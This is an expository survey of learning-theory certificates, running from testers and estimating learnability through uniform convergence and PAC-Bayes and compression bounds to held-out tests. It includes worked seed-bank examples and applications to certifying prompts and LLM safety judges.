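A tester that may decline to answer when its inputs don't look uniform sometimes needs about as few examples as one that assumes they are uniform. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) shows that both need order log n examples to test for an "and" of yes-or-no features, while a tester that must always answer needs about n. But the two differ greatly for monotone functions, where switching a feature on never turns a 1 into a 0. The tester that assumes uniform inputs needs about √n queries of its own choosing, while the one that must detect non-uniform inputs needs at least 2 to a power of order n^(1/4) if it picks all its queries in advance.

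### How much a linear predictor could explain

We can also use pairs of examples to answer a tolerant question. Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, estimate how well the best linear predictor would do, using samples far too small to find it. The label y is now a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The n features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity. If the covariance is different but known, the learner can transform the features to make it the identity.

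Let β be the average of y·x over the distribution, a vector with one entry per feature. For any coefficient vector b,

E[(y − b·x)²] = 1 − 2b·β + |b|² = (1 − |β|²) + |b − β|².

The first step uses E[(b·x)²] = |b|², which holds because the features are uncorrelated. The loss is lowest at b = β, where the predictor leaves a share 1 − |β|² of the variance unexplained. To find this share, the learner therefore needs only the length of β, not its direction.

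Now take two independent examples. Because they are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

E[y₁y₂ (x₁·x₂)] = E[y₁x₁] · E[y₂x₂] = β·β = |β|².

Each pair of examples gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of |β|². The estimator averages over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of the m examples.

Suppose there are n = 10,000 features and m = 2,000 examples. If the labels are pure noise, each pair's product has mean 0 and variance n, and different pairs are uncorrelated, so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(2n/(m(m − 1))), or about 0.07. If a linear predictor explains half the variance, the estimate is centred on 0.5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.08 for Gaussian features and noise, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

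Least squares cannot distinguish the two cases, because with fewer examples than features, some linear function fits almost any labels exactly and the lowest training error is zero in both. The learner also cannot recover β. The natural estimate, the sample average of y·x, has a total squared error of about n/m = 5, although |β|² is never more than 1. The squared length of this estimate exceeds |β|² by about 5 as well. Almost all of the excess comes from terms that pair an example with itself, which the estimator leaves out.

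Kong and Valiant prove that, with n features and m examples, their estimator's error is of order √(n + m)/m for any fixed confidence level, so order √n examples are enough for a fixed accuracy. The result holds for any relation between x and y with bounded fourth moments. No method can succeed with fewer than order √n examples, even at telling pure noise from labels that are 99% signal. In simulations with up to 50,000 features, the estimator recovered the true unexplained share of one third from fewer examples than features.

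The method depends heavily on the covariance of the inputs. If the covariance is an unknown matrix Σ, a linear predictor with coefficients β explains β·Σβ of the variance, but the pairs estimate β·Σ²β, which gives far too little weight to directions in which the inputs vary little. Kong and Valiant correct for this by multiplying along chains of three or more examples. The chains estimate β·Σ³β, β·Σ⁴β and so on, and a suitable weighted sum of the pair and chain estimates is close to β·Σβ. For an accuracy of ε, this takes a number of examples proportional to n^(1 − √ε), if the coefficients and the largest variance are bounded. That rate is the best possible, but for small ε it is barely less than n.

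Without any bounds, deciding saves no more than a constant factor in examples over learning, because the whole signal can lie in directions where the inputs hardly vary, with huge coefficients compensating for the small variation. Kong and Valiant show that no method can then distinguish perfectly linear labels from pure noise using fewer than c·n examples, for some constant c. Unlabelled data can restore the saving, because order n unlabelled examples are enough to estimate the covariance of well-behaved inputs. A seed bank that measures 10,000 markers could estimate the covariance before planting anything, then plant a much smaller number of seeds.

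Kong and Valiant's regression result estimates explained variance, which is not an error rate. For yes-or-no labels, they estimate the error of the best linear classifier only when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels follow a logistic model. The NP-hardness result for noisy halfspaces rules out any efficient method as general as their regression result. A certificate also needs a margin of error, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference for Multivariate High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2025) points out that estimating the standard error of the explained share takes more information than estimating the share itself.

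### Accurate rules without a certificate

The estimator can show that a good predictor exists even when nobody can find one. A learner can also have a good predictor without being able to show that it is good. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example with n possible inputs and the class of all functions that give the same label to all but at most √n of them.

Suppose a meter has a million equally common readings, and all but at most 1,000 of them lead to the same outcome. The staff plant one seed and predict its outcome for every other seed. The chance that they picked an exception is at most 0.1%. If they didn't, their rule is wrong for at most 0.1% of new seeds.

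This depends on the readings being spread evenly. If only 2,000 readings occur, equally often, and 1,000 of them are exceptions, the rule errs half the time. Dughmi and Pour ask for a certificate, a number that the staff can compute from unlabelled readings. Its average over samples must be at least as large as the rule's error, whatever the distribution of the readings.

Ten readings are not enough. A sample of ten from the 2,000 has no repeats about 98% of the time, and then it looks like a sample from the full million. The certificate must average at least 50% in the bad case, so it must average about 48% or more in the good case, where the true error is about 0.1%. Milder concentrations are harder to detect, and certifying an error of order 1/√n takes at least order √n unlabelled examples, or about 1,000 here.

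In *Relatively Smart II* (2026), Dughmi and Pour prove that if some member of the class labels the data perfectly, any learner that outputs a member with zero training error comes within a constant factor of every error rate that can be certified in this sense. The learner may need quadratically more examples than the certificate does.

### Checking somebody else's answer

The staff might also hire a consultant who has far more data and offers them a rule. If they only care about the 10% target, they can check the rule on relatively few fresh seeds. Checking that no other rule in the class does noticeably better is much harder, because it involves all the other rules too.

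*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies this setting, called PAC verification. The verifier has few examples, the prover may lie, and the verifier must either output a rule with true risk at most L* + α or reject. An earlier result shows that the verifier needs at least order √d/α² examples if the protocol has to work for every distribution. The paper adds a bound for protocols in which an honest prover has to succeed only under one stated input distribution, but no prover may deceive the verifier under any distribution. In such protocols, the verifier needs order √m examples if the class's average Rademacher complexity on m examples is still above 4α.

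For unions of k intervals, one protocol needs only order √k/α² examples, compared with k/α² for uniform convergence. The prover sends its rule together with a complete description of the distribution. The verifier uses its sample to test whether the description gives roughly the right error rate for every rule in the class. If so, it can work out from the description alone whether any rule has a lower error rate than the prover's.

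A verifier still needs labelled data when two provers compete. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers a verifier that must choose between two hypotheses, each defended by a different prover. Until the verifier sees a labelled example on which the hypotheses disagree, it can't refute a false claim that one of them is perfect. If they disagree on only a fraction η of inputs, finding such an example takes order 1/η labelled examples.

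## Large neural networks and language models

In binary classification, if a class lacks uniform convergence, no learner can succeed on it under every distribution, so requiring uniform convergence before certifying a hypothesis sacrifices little. In other learning problems, a learner can succeed without uniform convergence, and low training error is then much weaker evidence that a hypothesis is near-optimal than it appears.

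### Learning without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, describe a problem in which the learner looks for the centre of a cloud of points with missing coordinates. A hypothesis is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. Each example is a point and a mask that hides some of its coordinates, and the loss is the distance from the hypothesis to the point, measured over the visible coordinates.

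Suppose every point is the zero vector, and a fair coin decides whether each coordinate of each example is visible. The zero vector has no loss, so L* = 0. With ten examples, a given coordinate is hidden in all ten with probability 1/1,024. If there are d = 1,024 coordinates, the probability that at least one is always hidden is about 63%. The vector with a 1 in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere then has zero training loss. Its true loss is 1/2, because the coordinate is visible in a new example half the time. With infinitely many coordinates, such a vector almost surely exists at every sample size.

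The zero vector also has zero training loss here, so an ERM algorithm might return it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by adding a small term to the loss that favours entries close to 1. The empirical risk minimizer is then unique, and its true loss is at least 1/2 for any sample size, while the zero vector's is only 0.01.

The problem is still learnable by minimizing the training loss plus a penalty (λ/2)|h|². Because of the penalty, replacing one example moves the minimizer only slightly, so the loss at any point changes by at most 4L²/(λm), where L limits how fast the penalized loss can vary with h. With L = 1.1, λ = 0.1 and m = 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.005. Because of this property, called stability, the learner does about as well on examples it has seen as on new ones. As the sample grows, the learner can shrink λ in proportion to 1/√m, and its true loss approaches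 L*.

Capping the length of the vectors at r does not have the same effect. The gap is still r/2, and no single r works for both a cloud at zero and a cloud at distance 1.

Ebtekar and colleagues list multiclass classification as another setting where learning is possible without uniform convergence. In a simple case, each set A of moisture readings has a rule that labels the readings in A with the set's name, "A", and all other readings "normal". If every seed is normal, the rule whose set contains every reading except the 10,000 sampled ones makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong on almost every new seed.

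If some rule in the same class is perfect, a cautious learner does very well. It predicts "normal" everywhere until it sees another label, which identifies the correct rule. Its error on new seeds can exceed 0.03% only if the correct set contains more than 0.03% of seeds and the sample includes none from that set, which happens with probability below 5%.

In both examples, one hypothesis with zero training error is perfect and another is useless. We therefore can't judge a hypothesis by its training error unless we also know how the learner chose it. The lowest training error, M, is more informative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that every learnable problem has a stable learner whose training loss approaches M. The learner's true loss approaches L*, and stability keeps the two losses close on average, so M approaches L*.

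Large networks lack even this guarantee, because a class that fits random labels is not learnable under every distribution. But a network only has to work on one distribution, with one training algorithm. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence may fail to explain generalization in this setting, even though it is necessary for learnability in general.

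### The Nagarajan–Kolter construction

One response to the random-label experiments was to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, studied the tightest version of this approach. They kept only the classifiers that an algorithm outputs on typical samples from one distribution, and looked for the smallest bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for all these classifiers on every typical sample.

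Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on m examples. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. Training starts from zero weights and adds y times the input for each example. The signal weights become 2m·u, and the noise weights become the sum of each example's noise multiplied by its label.

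The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of the inputs. With m = 10,000 and D = 10,000,000, the noise part of that sum varies by about 1.

| Input | Signal contributes | Noise contributes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a new example | 4y | about 0 | correct, except for about 1 in 25,000 |
| a training example | 4y | about 32y | correct |
| a training example with its noise reversed | 4y | about −32y | wrong |

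Reversing the noise in every training example produces a second sample. The classifier misclassifies every example in this second sample, even though the sample is exactly as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform margin may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but these must be the same samples for every classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter show that if δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its twin both remain whichever samples we exclude. The classifier trained on that sample has a true risk near zero but an error of 100% on the twin, so the margin must be close to 1. Removing bad classifiers doesn't reduce the margin, since all the remaining classifiers have very low true risk.

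They found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the sample size m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Yet when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point.

Published bounds were also poor on handwritten digits. For a five-layer network trained on m examples, one at a time, the test error fell as m^(−0.43), while two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds were better with larger batches.

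### One-sided bounds and surrogates

A high error on the twin does not make a pass wrong. A pass is wrong only if a hypothesis's true risk is well above its training error, and here the true risk is far below it. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover one-sided bounds. They reply that existing techniques in effect control both sides, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated for one side only, are nearly vacuous in their example.

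*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) explains why no similar impossibility result can exist for one-sided bounds. If a learner works, we can keep only the samples on which it works and the hypotheses it outputs on them. These hypotheses all have low true risk, so none has a true risk far above its training error. Using this argument to certify a hypothesis would be circular, because we have to know that the learner works before we can choose the samples. The paper shows that a one-sided margin may exist, but gives no way to compute it.

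One-sided convergence can also fail for classes that people would naturally choose. Zhou and colleagues study linear regression with a few signal features, a huge number of weak junk features, and Gaussian label noise of variance σ². Many linear functions fit the sample exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights. This function uses the junk features to fit the label noise. Those features barely affect its predictions on new inputs, so its true risk approaches σ², the lowest possible.

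An obvious class is the set of all functions whose weights are no larger than the learner's. Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest gap in this class grows without limit as the sample grows. They conjectured that the one-sided gap does too, and Ebtekar and colleagues have since proved this when there is at least one signal feature.

Zhou and colleagues considered only the functions in the class that fit the sample exactly. For these, a uniform bound is tight enough to prove that the learner's risk approaches σ². The argument needs both small weights and an exact fit. It also assumes Gaussian inputs and an unlimited number of junk features, so it explains one learner's success but doesn't certify hypotheses trained on real data.

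Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different hypothesis. They choose a surrogate q that resembles the learned hypothesis ĥ but belongs to a class with uniform convergence, and split the gap into three parts:

L_D(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ) = [L_D(ĥ) − L_D(q)] + [L_D(q) − L_S(q)] + [L_S(q) − L_S(ĥ)].

In the linear example, q can be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This leaves q with few weights, so uniform convergence makes L_D(q) − L_S(q) small. Both classifiers fit the sample perfectly, so L_S(q) − L_S(ĥ) is zero. The remaining term is the difference in true risk between ĥ and q. Uniform convergence cannot control this term, but we can calculate it here because we know that the noise weights hardly affect new inputs.

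Nagarajan and Kolter object that a bound on the stripped-down classifier doesn't fully explain why the original one works. Negrea and colleagues accept that other techniques have to handle the unexplained part. The objection matters less for a certificate, since the learner only needs to measure how often the two classifiers disagree on new inputs, which doesn't require labels.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

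A computed certificate for a large model usually starts from the Occam's razor bound, the union bound in which each hypothesis h gets its own share δ·P(h) of the failure probability. The learner fixes the weights P(h) before seeing the sample, and they add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With equal weights, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|, and this is the one-sided margin for a finite class.

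PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that outputs a probability distribution Q over hypotheses and draws one at random for each prediction. P is now a probability distribution too, called the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

average of L_D(h) under Q ≤ average of L_S(h) under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q. If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the KL term is ln(1/P(h)) again. If Q is spread evenly over 1,000 hypotheses with the same prior weight, the term is smaller by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A learner can therefore get a smaller KL term when many hypotheses work equally well.

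The prior must not depend on the sample used to compute the bound. Otherwise the learner could put all the weight on ĥ after seeing the data, which is the same mistake as choosing a class that contains only ĥ. The learner may use separate data to choose the prior, for instance by training on one half of the examples and computing the bound on the other.

Like the VC dimension, the formula is no basis for preferring one prior over another. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that relabelling the hypotheses in the same way in P and Q does not change the bound on the gap.

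Compression is one way to choose a prior. If a fixed decoder can rebuild a hypothesis from b bits, and no code is a prefix of another, the learner can give that hypothesis the weight 2^(−b). This weight contributes b·ln 2 to the complexity term in the bound, or about 0.69 per bit.

The description length of a whole language model is far too large for a useful bound, but the learner can freeze a model trained on other data and adapt it slightly. The decoder includes the frozen model, so only the adaptation adds to the description length, not the model's billions of weights.

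### Prompts as a hypothesis class

The simplest way to adapt a language model is to prompt it. Suppose the seed bank asks a frozen model to predict germination from the collector's notes. Each prompt is a hypothesis, and the number of prompts of a given length is finite. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads) gives about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. With 10,000 seeds and δ = 0.05, the one-sided margin that holds for all these prompts at once is 0.075.

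The staff could therefore pass a 10% target with a ten-token prompt that errs on 2.5% of the sample, no matter how they found the prompt. They could hardly ever rule out the class, since nobody can try 10^47 prompts. A very long prompt could even contain the notes and outcomes of the sampled seeds, so M could be close to zero whatever L* is.

Giving every prompt equal weight wastes most of the failure probability on gibberish. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) instead took the probability a language model assigns to a prompt's text as the prior. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to detect hate speech in online comments, and searched automatically for the prompt with the best bound. The table shows three of their results, all at 90% confidence.

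| Text before the prompt when computing the prior | Goal of the search | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | lowest bound | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| a sentence describing the task | lowest bound | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| a sentence describing the task | lowest training error | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |

The prompt with the 46.8% bound was "Is this hate speech?". The language model, given the sentence about the task, assigned it a probability of e^(−17.4). Equal weights on all five-token strings from the 50,257-token vocabulary would have given it only e^(−54). The search for accuracy alone produced a long definition of hate speech with probability e^(−83), which is why its bound was useless.

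Even the best bound is more than four times the test error, and Madras and colleagues say it may not be low enough to be useful. Part of the looseness comes from the formula. The best prompt had about 160 examples, and the KL bound with the same prior and training error would give about 35%. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that optimizing the bound finds better prompts.

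### Guarantees for language-model judges

Larger samples allow much tighter results. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing safety models, with up to 8 billion weights, on four datasets of 792 to 300,567 examples. They used the same examples for training and for the certificate.

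The usual way to adapt such a model, LoRA, trains small matrices that modify the frozen weights. On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, these matrices took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and the bound was 100%. Lamb and colleagues instead trained as little as one number per layer and rounded it to a few bits. For a model with 32 layers, one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they used one scale for the whole model, which reduced the total from 576 bits to 80.

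These savings matter most for small samples. With 792 examples and a training error of 10%, their formula gives a bound of about 27% for an 80-bit adaptation and 59% for a 576-bit one.

On BeaverTails, the certified error rates of the compact judges were between 16.9% and 22.6% at 95% confidence. With so many examples, the formula adds only about one percentage point to the training error of a judge with a 144-bit adaptation, so the bounds mostly reflect the judges' actual mistakes. However, the compact judges' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than that of ordinary LoRA, whose error could not be certified this way.

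Each certificate covers one judge and one source of responses. If the developer changes the model that writes the responses, its instructions, or the mix of user requests, the certificate no longer applies.

### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, turned the surrogate idea into a computable certificate for an unmodified network. If the network f is wrong on an input, then either the surrogate q is wrong too or the two disagree. So

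L_D(f) ≤ L_D(q) + the probability that f and q disagree.

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on L_D(q), and a fresh unlabelled sample gives one on the probability of disagreement. The table gives the results for image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10, at 99% confidence.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| bound from weight sizes, no surrogate | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
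| surrogate with a compressed adaptation of 30 to 40 bytes | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| measured test error of the full network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The bounds that use a surrogate are about three to ten times the measured error. On CIFAR10, much of the excess is unavoidable with the compressed surrogate, which misclassifies about 15% of test images. An image that the surrogate gets wrong and the full network gets right counts twice, as a mistake and as a disagreement. Even with unlimited data, the method could not certify an error below about 24% with this surrogate.

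The results for language models are weaker. Bazinet and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on product reviews, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The test loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152. For the smaller DistilBERT, the test loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059.

### Held-out samples

The best certificates for image classifiers in the table came from testing the surrogate on data not used to train it. The same method works directly on the full network, whatever its size, if the learner can hold out some labelled examples.

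With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012 for one hypothesis and 0.022 for the best of 1,000. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments misclassified 14.25% of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. The margin for its whole class was about 730, but if the test images played no part in building the network, its true error is at most about 15.5% with 95% confidence.

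In the prompt experiment, a second sample of the same size would have been enough for a better certificate. At 90% confidence, the margin for one prompt on 160 fresh examples is 0.085, so a prompt with 11.2% error on them would get a bound of about 20%. But this takes another 160 labelled examples, and Lamb and colleagues developed their method for cases where such examples are scarce.

Suppose the seed bank's staff write 1,000 prompts and test them all on 10,000 seeds that they did not use while writing the prompts. If the best prompt makes 770 mistakes, its true error is below 10%, so the staff have proved that a good prompt exists by finding one.

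If the best prompt makes 1,123 mistakes or more, none of the 1,000 prompts meets the target. This result covers only those prompts, so another prompt or a little fine-tuning might still get the same model below 10%, and a held-out test cannot rule that out. The lowest training error over the whole class could rule it out in principle, but for a large network that error is zero on almost any sample.

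Both verdicts assume that the model was not trained on the test examples. If they were in the pretraining text, the model depends on the sample, and so does every prompt or adaptation built on it. Suppose a model's true error is 20%, and it has memorized the answers to 1,000 of the 10,000 test items. Its measured error will be about 18%. Adding the margin gives 19.2%, which is below the true error, so the certificate is wrong. Memorizing about 600 items is enough to lower the measured error by the full margin.

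Memorized answers usually make a model look better than it is, so a model that fails despite leakage is probably still a poor one. But the 95% confidence no longer applies, because the proof assumes that the hypothesis does not depend on the test sample.

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds have the same weakness, because the frozen model is part of the prior. Lamb and colleagues require a base model that is independent of the certification sample. Llama Guard 3, one of the safety model families they adapted, was released after BeaverTails appeared in 2023, and outsiders cannot easily check whether its developers trained on that dataset. The safest test examples are those nobody had written down when the model's training ended, such as the outcomes of seeds that had not yet germinated.
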